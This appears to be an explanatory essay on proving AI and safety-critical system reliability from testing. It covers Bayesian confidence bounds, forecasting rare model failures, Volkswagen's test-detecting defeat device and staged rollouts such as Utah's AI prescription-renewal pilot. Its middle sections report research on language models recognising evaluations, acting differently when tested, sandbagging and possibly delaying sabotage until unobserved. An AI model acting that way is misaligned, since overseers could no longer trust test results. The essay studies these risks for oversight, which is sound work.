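*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars and extended it to tests with a few failures. The table uses the formula above for tests with no failures, with b set to the death rate for human driving and ε to a hundredth of that rate.

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they beat human drivers |
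|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the cars are good enough needs about the same distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. (Their 95% is a confidence level, not a probability that the cars are good enough.) Strong prior evidence can save 200 million miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting this evidence from simulations, careful checks of the car's safety systems, and the record of how often similar systems turned out to be as good as their makers believed.

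The worst prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest chance that software will handle its next m uses without a failure, and the prior that produces it differs from the one above. An assessor therefore can't assume that the worst prior for one claim is cautious for another.

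### When clean tests stop adding confidence

Fast computers can now run tens of thousands of simulated tests overnight. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier argument, that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulation and the automatic scorer can be trusted. If the scorer can't recognise a certain kind of failure, running more tests won't show how rare that failure is.

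Salako and Zhao build this doubt into the calculation, using the example of a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target is one failure in 10,000 demands, the figure set for a backup protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station. Their model has one number for how often the system fails and a second for how likely one failure is to follow another. In the extreme case, all the tests have the same result as the first. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

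Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times stricter than the target. The assessor also allows a 5% chance that the tests are correlated in a way that lets successes cluster. In the worst case, if the tests are correlated this way, the system misses the target but still passes every test.

| Clean tests | Confidence in the target if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
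|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With the 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, although the system never fails. At first, the clean results mostly count against bad systems whose tests are independent, because these would probably have failed. Once those are nearly excluded, the main remaining explanations are a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands and a bad system whose tests can't expose it. The good system has only about a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, while the bad one is almost certain to pass that many of its own tests, so a perfect record that long is better evidence for the bad system.

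The table shows the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. The low figure after a million clean tests means that those beliefs no longer support the claim, not that the reactor is dangerous. A system that fails once in ten million demands would easily produce the same record, but the assessor never claimed to have evidence for anything that good. The assessor needs to find out why the results are so clean.

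The result changes if the system might have no faults at all. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao consider a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it is fault-free. A fault-free system passes every test, so clean results never count against it. With the same 5% doubt, confidence in the target rises and levels off at

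0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 93%

After a system has passed many tests, more passes can't further raise confidence that serious failures are rare enough, because a bad system would get almost the same results as a perfect one if the tests were uninformative. The assessor has to investigate the tests instead, for example by planting known failures to see whether the scorer catches them, or by checking that the test cases are as demanding as real ones.

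Salako and Zhao also found that a test with a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than one with none. A failure followed by a success rules out the most worrying explanation, that every test simply repeats the first result. However, the test must be longer, especially if failures come in a row.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass or a failure is very little information to get from one trial. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester can also measure how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, use this to predict failures that never occurred in the test:

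1. Collect some queries that resemble those the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
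4. Plot those scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the highest scores follow the same pattern, called a Gumbel tail, which makes the line approximately straight.

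Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The first figure is typical of the worst query in 100 and the second of the worst in 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The model would then have roughly a 1.7% chance of misbehaving on the worst of 100,000 queries, although the tester would probably never have seen it misbehave.

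Small risks also add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the probability of seeing it at least once would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

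A forecast counts as accurate even when it is off by a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, and some forecasts missed by much more. The method is probably more useful for warning that a problem will appear as use grows than for showing that a system is safe enough. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions a day. The models tested were Anthropic's from 2024, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

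The method mainly assumes that the queries in use will come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that people who want harmful answers will adapt their requests to whatever works. The test also has to show at least a trace of the behaviour. If the hospital's system misreads one unusual drug name every time and gets all the others right, testing it on 300 prescriptions without that name won't reveal any trace of the problem, however often the tester repeats them.

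### Evidence from outside the test

Knowledge of a program's design can support a claim about any number of future uses, which testing alone can't. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory of certification that starts from confidence that software has no faults. A fault-free program never fails, so someone who is 90% confident that a program is fault-free can expect at least a 90% chance that it will work every time, however often it is used. With only clean tests and a flat prior, that chance keeps shrinking as the number of uses grows.

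It is hard to justify the 90%. A good record with earlier products helps only modestly. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, the flat prior gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance, or 92%, of being reliable enough, and only if it is like the others. Mathematical proofs can justify more confidence in small programs, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes or rest on a wrong description of the program and its surroundings. In their 2011 review, they complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

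This kind of evidence is more useful for the simpler parts around a large language model, because nobody can plausibly claim that the model itself is free of faults. The hospital could add an ordinary program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight. Engineers can read every line of that program and test it at each limit. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about cars, where a separate safety system may only need to bring the car to a safe stop.

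A second AI system is a less reliable safeguard than its own error rate suggests. Suppose the dosing system and an AI checker each fail on 1% of prescriptions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 1 in 10,000. But suppose 2% of prescriptions are hard to read, each system independently fails on half of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each still fails on 1% overall, but both fail on 0.5%, which is 50 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The combined programs were more reliable than single ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent. The hospital should therefore test the checker on prescriptions that the first system got wrong.

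The hospital can also reduce the harm a failure can do. It might let the system set doses only for drugs where a wrong dose within the permitted range causes mild, temporary effects, and send every other prescription to a pharmacist. If this cuts the average cost of a failure from $500,000 to $500, the possible loss at a 1% failure rate falls from $10 million to $10,000 a year. The same 300 clean trials might then be enough, provided the dose limit works.

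Repairs can also limit the total harm. Bishop, a software safety researcher, argues that safety claims should take account of outside protection against accidents and of engineers' repairs after failures. If engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, and add no new ones, the number of failures can't exceed the number of faults, however long the system runs. This helps only if the patient can survive the first failure.

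## What if the system can tell a test from real use?

Every spot check relies on the system behaving in the test as it would in use. If the system behaves differently in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years, more trials only tighten the bound on its failure rate under test conditions, and that bound doesn't apply to real work.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators measure a new car's exhaust while it drives on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds. Because the schedule is public and always the same, software in the car can look for it.

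Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out Volkswagen's method from the engine software and its documentation:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Most ordinary starts met these conditions too.
2. If they were in range, the car began in its clean mode, with the settings needed to pass a test.
3. The software then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. It stored upper and lower limits on that distance for each test schedule it could recognise.
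4. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every schedule, the software switched to its normal driving mode, which polluted more.

A version from 2009 stored seven sets of limits. Later versions stored ten, and three of these also used the steering wheel's angle, since a driver doesn't need to steer on rollers. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees ruled those three out.

Volkswagen's software could often mistake a real drive for a test and still serve its purpose, because the mistake only made the car run clean for longer. Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices, the legal term for such mechanisms, in 406 of the 926 versions of engine software they examined.

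A system can also come to behave differently in tests because of a change made to fix another problem. In the early 1990s, General Motors changed the fuel mixture in some Cadillacs to stop the engine stalling when the air conditioning was on. The change increased carbon monoxide emissions, but regulators missed the increase because they tested the cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

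Volkswagen's software was discovered because engineers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. Two of the cars also went through the standard test in a state laboratory. The report doesn't name the makers, but the university later confirmed that these two were Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015).

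| Nitrogen oxides, grams per km | Legal limit | Laboratory | Road (range of route averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 |

On their worst routes, the cars emitted about 35 and 19 times the legal limit, or 68 and 51 times their own laboratory results. The gap is too large to be instrument error, because the portable instrument agreed with the laboratory's to within 20% when both measured the same car. The engines were also warm at the start of each road test, which normally lowers emissions.

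More laboratory tests would only have made the wrong conclusion seem better supported. The second car's three laboratory runs were already very consistent, and Thompson and colleagues took the two passes to confirm that the cars were working as intended. They suggested ordinary reasons for the high readings on the road, such as a catalyst that was too small. The third car supported that kind of explanation, because it stayed near the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on a mountain road.

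The road tests revealed a gap but not its cause. In September 2015, regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second group of settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

### Can a model tell?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not it then behaves differently. Volkswagen's engineers wrote explicit rules for recognising a test and for how the car should then behave. A language model learns its habits in training, so a tester has to check separately whether it can recognise a test, whether its output mentions being tested, and whether its behaviour changes.

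Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open models 500 chat transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and measured how well the models could tell the two apart. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

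Much of this skill depended on layout. The best score fell to 0.622 on another set of 5,733 prompts, in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The score of one model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is no better than guessing, because it labelled almost anything formatted like a benchmark as a test.

That is only partly reassuring. Volkswagen's software also used crude clues, which worked because real driving rarely matched them. If a firm tests an agent with tidy numbered questions and then sends it forwarded emails, the agent can tell the two apart by layout alone. The models in the study were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so stronger models may be better at telling tests from real use.

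### Does it say so?

Testers usually look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning and answers for remarks such as "this may be a test". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such remarks with signals inside six open models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed sentences like "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used the average difference in activity between the two kinds of sentence as a scale for measuring new prompts.

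In every model, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But when each model answered 1,000 benchmark questions three times, at least 93.9% of its answers contained no sign that it recognized a test. The questions that produced the strongest internal signals were hardly more likely to prompt a remark about being tested, with correlations below 0.19.

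The internal signal may partly reflect subject and style, since benchmark questions differ from chat messages in both. But it seems to have some connection with testing, because the models commented more often on being tested when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal.

A drop in such remarks is therefore hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model brought up being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only these remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

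Asking afterwards can also mislead, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model didn't have while working. Donnelly and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign using three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity. None did so reliably, even though the trained model mostly reacted to obvious clues. Contag and colleagues could write a program to search hundreds of versions of Volkswagen's software for the defeat device, but nothing as dependable exists yet for language models.

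### Does its behaviour change?

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied the wording around them. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Both statements lowered compliance, whereas they should have had opposite effects if the models were simply being more careful in tests.

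Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant change, and these went in both directions. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. The models best at recognising tests were least affected by the wording.

Changing the prompt can alter behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing, so Nayan and colleagues also directly altered the internal signal that separates "test" from "real use" in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. This changed its compliance with harmful requests by up to 7.5 points, while random alterations of the same size had no such effect. Surprisingly, the model complied more when they pushed the signal towards "test" and less when they pushed it towards "real use". A safety test would make a model like that look more dangerous than it is.

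Other research is just as mixed. According to the review by Donnelly and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed in size and direction across models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models, and the answers changed little or not at all.

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a model refuses or misbehaves. Recognising a test may matter less for a capability such as reading invoices, because an agent that can't read a smudged total will get it wrong in any setting. The score is misleading only if the agent could have done better or worse than it did. A model may underperform on purpose, and a low score then understates its ability. Ordinary reasons for failure, such as a poor prompt, are easier to check and worth ruling out first.

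### Stakes as a clue

The low stakes of a spot check can help a model recognize it as a test. The bookkeeper's test invoices carry last year's dates, the firm has already paid them, and the agent has no way to send money. None of that is true in real use. A model could respond to any of these differences, just as Volkswagen's software responded to the steering wheel. How often models do this is uncertain, but the test can't rule it out because all its cases share the same clues.

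Making the test look important doesn't solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. One language model played the user and the computer system while another did the work. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message format of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

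They checked how realistic the simulation was using records of their own institute's use of Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the simulation ran the same tasks again. They then showed models one real record and one simulated one, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

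The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, and their explanations often cited the greater sensitivity and higher stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task. Better simulation removes only the first kind. If nobody has yet given a model a certain kind of power, an offer of that power is a good reason to suspect a test.

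A hospital would have the same difficulty with its dosing system. The hospital can't risk a real overdose, so it has to invent a patient, a medical history and the nurses' replies, and any of these might look fake. Even a perfectly realistic case would stand out if the system had only ever handled routine prescriptions.

A system's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a test's results less if it also arises in real use. If real emergencies look as odd to the system as simulated ones, it may suspect a test in both and behave the same way. The simulation would then still be a fair guide to how the system behaves in an emergency.

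Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but they caution that a model might wait to commit sabotage until it was confident nobody would catch it. The simulator could also rewind a conversation and try again if the model mentioned testing. They acknowledge that this might only have made the model's suspicion harder to see.

For ordinary work, the study supports building tests from real records. The bookkeeper can send the test invoices through the normal inbox, with current dates and the agent's usual tools, while a colleague holds back any payments. Tests built this way omit any kind of case missing from the records. A firm that has never received a fraudulent invoice has no real one to copy, and an invented one may look like a test.

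### Checking during use

Another remedy is to run checks without announcing them. A car maker, for example, can't program a car to recognise a test schedule that the company hasn't seen. After the Volkswagen case, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

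At the firm, a colleague could slip one faulty invoice into the inbox each week, on a random day, and stop the payment if the agent approves it. If the agent catches all 52 in a year, the upper bound on its miss rate is 5.6%. That bound applies only to the kinds of fault the colleague thought to plant. An agent with access to the order system might also recognize a planted invoice because it has no matching delivery. Some cases are too dangerous to plant, because the test could cause the harm if the colleague failed to step in.

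The firm can also compare the agent's test results with its results in real use, which is how the engineers caught Volkswagen. Suppose the agent made 2 mistakes on 100 test invoices. The bookkeeper picks 100 invoices the agent handled in real work, redoes them by hand, and finds 10 mistakes. If the true error rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear in only about 3% of such comparisons.

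The gap alone doesn't show that the agent recognised the test, since this month's invoices may be harder. To find out, the bookkeeper can put the same 100 invoices through the test set-up, several times if the agent's answers vary. If it still makes about 10 mistakes, the invoices are probably the reason. If it makes only 2, something about the set-up changes how the agent performs, and the earlier test score is no guide to real use. The cause could still be ordinary, such as a shorter prompt or a faster connection.

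A comparison can't reveal mistakes that are equally common in both settings, or mistakes that the person rechecking the work also makes. The result also depends on which part of real use the tester samples. Thompson and colleagues drove the second Volkswagen almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, and its emissions averaged six times the legal limit. The car met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so a tester who took only a short drive there would have found nothing wrong.

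Rare, high-stakes cases are the hardest to compare because there may be no real ones to sample. The hospital could run its dosing system in shadow mode, with doctors deciding without seeing its output, and collect real emergencies. At three a year, it would have only 15 after five years, and even a perfect record on those would be consistent with a failure rate of 18%.

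## How can reliance be extended in steps?

Neither the hospital nor the firm can test everything before relying on its system, but both can start with limited, closely checked use and expand it as the record grows. Each step should provide evidence that the previous step couldn't, and a failure should do no more harm than the user can bear.

### Five steps

| Step | New evidence | What a failure can cost |
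|---|---|---|
| Old cases with known answers | Whether the system can do the work at all | Almost nothing |
| Shadow mode | How it does on current cases, compared with people who haven't seen its output | Wasted time, or a leak of confidential data |
| Use with every output reviewed | Whether people can work with it and catch its mistakes | Mistakes the reviewer misses |
| Use with a sample reviewed | How often it makes mistakes when nobody corrects them first | Mistakes outside the sample |
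| Wider use | Rare failures and unfamiliar kinds of case | Many mistakes before anyone notices |

The bookkeeper took the first step with last year's invoices. In shadow mode, the agent would process this month's 400 invoices while the bookkeeper decides on each one as usual, without seeing the agent's verdict. Collecting current cases this way takes little extra work, because the bookkeeper decides on every invoice anyway. A colleague would then check who was right in each disagreement.

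A month in shadow mode includes only about 8 faulty invoices. Even if the agent catches all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 31%, compared with 3.1% if it catches all 96 or so from last year. Shadow mode is therefore more useful for counting false alarms and checking whether this year's invoices differ from last year's.

Once the bookkeeper sees the agent's verdicts, safety depends on how well people review them. Suppose the bookkeeper working alone misses 3% of faults. The agent misses 5%, but an attentive reviewer catches 80% of those, so 1% get through. After a few months without trouble, the reviewer might catch only 20% of the agent's misses. Then 4% get through, which is worse than the bookkeeper working alone. A colleague can test how carefully the reviewer is checking by occasionally changing the agent's verdict on a faulty invoice to "approved" and seeing whether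 the reviewer objects.

Reviewing only a sample is the first step that saves much work, and also the first in which a mistake can reach a supplier unreviewed.

### Utah's three phases

Utah is taking the last three steps with real patients. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals.

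A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. If everything fits the medical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new prescription or change a treatment. The list of permitted drugs originally had 192 entries and excluded controlled substances.

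The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases. The last column below gives the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate if the doctors find no errors, counting one renewal per patient.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Error rate still possible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
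| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% (both phases together) |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), Doctronic's founders say that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the system in its first year. With 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 errors and a rate of 0.24% would mean 48. The head of the American Medical Association told Nolan that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale.

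Early reports counted the 250 reviews differently. Nolan gives the company's version, in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also gives 250 for each class of drug. But under the agreement, the count is the first 250 patients in total, and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes the contract the same way.

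Reviewing 250 cases in each of the agreement's nine drug classes would take 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients in total, some classes would hardly come up. For example, only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar medicines. If patients asked for every drug equally often, doctors would see about six or seven requests for that class in phase one. Seven reviews without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of 35%.

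The number of reviews in phase two is also uncertain. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. That would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and finding no errors in either phase would rule out only error rates above 0.85%. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the rules may have changed since the agreement.

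The agreement also doesn't set a score the AI has to reach, though it lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. Utah could therefore explain away a bad result more easily than the bookkeeper could.

### Why 99.2% and 91% measure different things

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care cases that it released in July 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, or 496 of the 500, presumably because different diagnoses often call for the same treatment. The company's own scientists wrote the study and no independent experts reviewed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

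In May the state published results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

| | 99.2% | 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose a new complaint and propose treatment | Decide whether to continue an existing prescription |
| Cases counted | All 500 urgent-care cases | Only requests for which the AI recommended renewal |
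| Compared with | The clinician's own treatment plan | A doctor's opinion of the AI's recommendation |

The lower figure doesn't mean that the AI got worse, because the 99.2% wasn't evidence about renewals, which require checking whether a drug that once suited a patient still does. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic could have produced some by taking the first two steps, running the AI on old renewal requests and then in shadow mode at a clinic.

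The May figures also include the cases that the AI didn't approve. Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 72. The doctor would agree with about 66 of these and want more information, such as laboratory results, on the other 6. The AI would pass the remaining 28 to a doctor, who would think that about 19 needed a doctor and 9 didn't. The doctor and the AI would agree on about 85 requests. The AI's excessive caution in the 9 cases delayed patients but didn't make them less safe. The state's office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

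The results also include a higher figure of 97%, but it is biased upward. A second doctor reviewed each recommended renewal that the first doctor didn't approve, and the 97% counts cases where at least one of the two approved. Nobody reviewed the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so the second review could only raise the score.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around the 91% would be about 86% to 94%. With 50 requests, the interval would be much wider.

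The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in the first three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors on a published scale of medical risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks the safeguards protect ordinary users. These results are encouraging, but a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so they are evidence about the AI and a doctor working together. The later phases mostly remove the doctor.

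### Keeping people's judgement independent

The doctors in Utah reviewed recommendations the AI had already made, which may have swayed some of them to agree. They also relied on information the AI had gathered, so if it didn't ask about a stomach ulcer, the doctor might never have learned of one. And they work for Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next phase.

Uganda's health ministry avoided the first of these problems in a pilot of an AI system that helps village health workers assess people with fevers. The news site iAfrica reports that during the first phase, in four districts, the AI interpreted each case but the health workers couldn't see its answer, so they couldn't have been deferring to it when their answers matched. A review after four months found very high agreement.

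The organisers haven't published the agreement rate or the number of cases, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because the AI and the health workers could misread the same kind of test. The phase did reveal practical problems that a test on old cases would have missed, including shortages of supplies, poor devices and unreliable connections.

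In the second phase, over the following three months, the health workers will see the AI's answers, because shadow mode can't show what people do with advice. According to iAfrica, an AI system reduced clinical errors in a study at Penda Health in Kenya, but clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of its critical safety warnings. Following the alerts might have prevented two patients' deaths. Health workers could also make the opposite mistake and accept whatever a usually reliable system suggests, a habit called automation bias.

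Utah could measure this without delaying its pilot. Doctors would decide a random half of requests before seeing the AI's recommendation. If their decisions matched 91% of the recommendations they had seen and 80% of those they hadn't, the gap would probably be due to deference. The state could then judge the AI by the lower figure.

### Objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, so it isn't clerical work. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

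The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that a licensed doctor still reviewed every refill, so patients already received the normal standard of care. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports every month, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

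That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it is a much weaker answer to the board's concern about renewals without a doctor. Under the letter, the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but the letter doesn't define that term or specify how many cases would be enough.

The state gave a better reply on the substance in May. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office argued that ordinary renewals often fall short of what the board described. Covering doctors approve many requests from a queue with limited review, and pharmacists in most states can issue an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The AI should therefore be compared with actual practice rather than ideal practice. But the office also conceded that missing medical records matter most in chronic illness, which is all the pilot covers, and that precise national data on how carefully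 doctors review renewals are limited. Nobody can yet say, then, whether the AI does better or worse than doctors.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised other objections in a medical journal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises them: there was little evidence before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability for errors. In addition, an expiring prescription gives doctors a reason to see a patient and check on other health problems, and automatic renewals may remove that opportunity. Even an AI that made every renewal decision correctly could do harm in this way, which an agreement rate would not measure.

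The state has since acted on several of these points. It published the five-month results, started an independent review and set up a joint working group with the board. The memorandum proposed deleting the clause that disclaimed malpractice, removing the heart drug flecainide from the list, and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. It also proposed that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The Inquirer reported that by July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

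These changes support starting small, because doctors noticed risky drugs on the list while a doctor was still checking every renewal. The changes also support consulting people like the board earlier, because a doctor could have spotted flecainide before any patient used the system.

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare, although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The American College of Physicians opposes that move until independently validated evidence shows it is safe. The state's programme has grown, and in October *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

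### How a safe record can justify wider use

New aircraft also go into service without enough tests to cover their whole lifetime. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million flights or more over its lifetime. Rushby explains that certification can still be reasonable because regulators at first need confidence only in the next six months, when few of the aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet.

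Bishop and colleagues developed a version of this for self-driving cars and called it confidence bootstrapping, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The developer releases the cars in stages. Before each stage, an assessor calculates the lowest probability, consistent with the evidence, that the cars will complete it without a failure.

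How far this works depends on what the assessor believed at the start. Let p be the confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, n the number of clean uses so far, and m the number of uses in the next stage. If the system does have a fault, let q be its failure rate. The chance of a clean next stage is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n + m)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. The table compares this with the flat prior, which gives no extra probability to the system being fault-free.

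| Size of the next stage, compared with the record so far | Chance of no failure, flat prior | Lowest chance of no failure, if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 97% |
| 3 times as large | 25% | 95% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% |

The clean record raises the assessor's 90% to 97% for a stage of the same size. It adds less as the next stage grows, so it is most useful when the steps are small.

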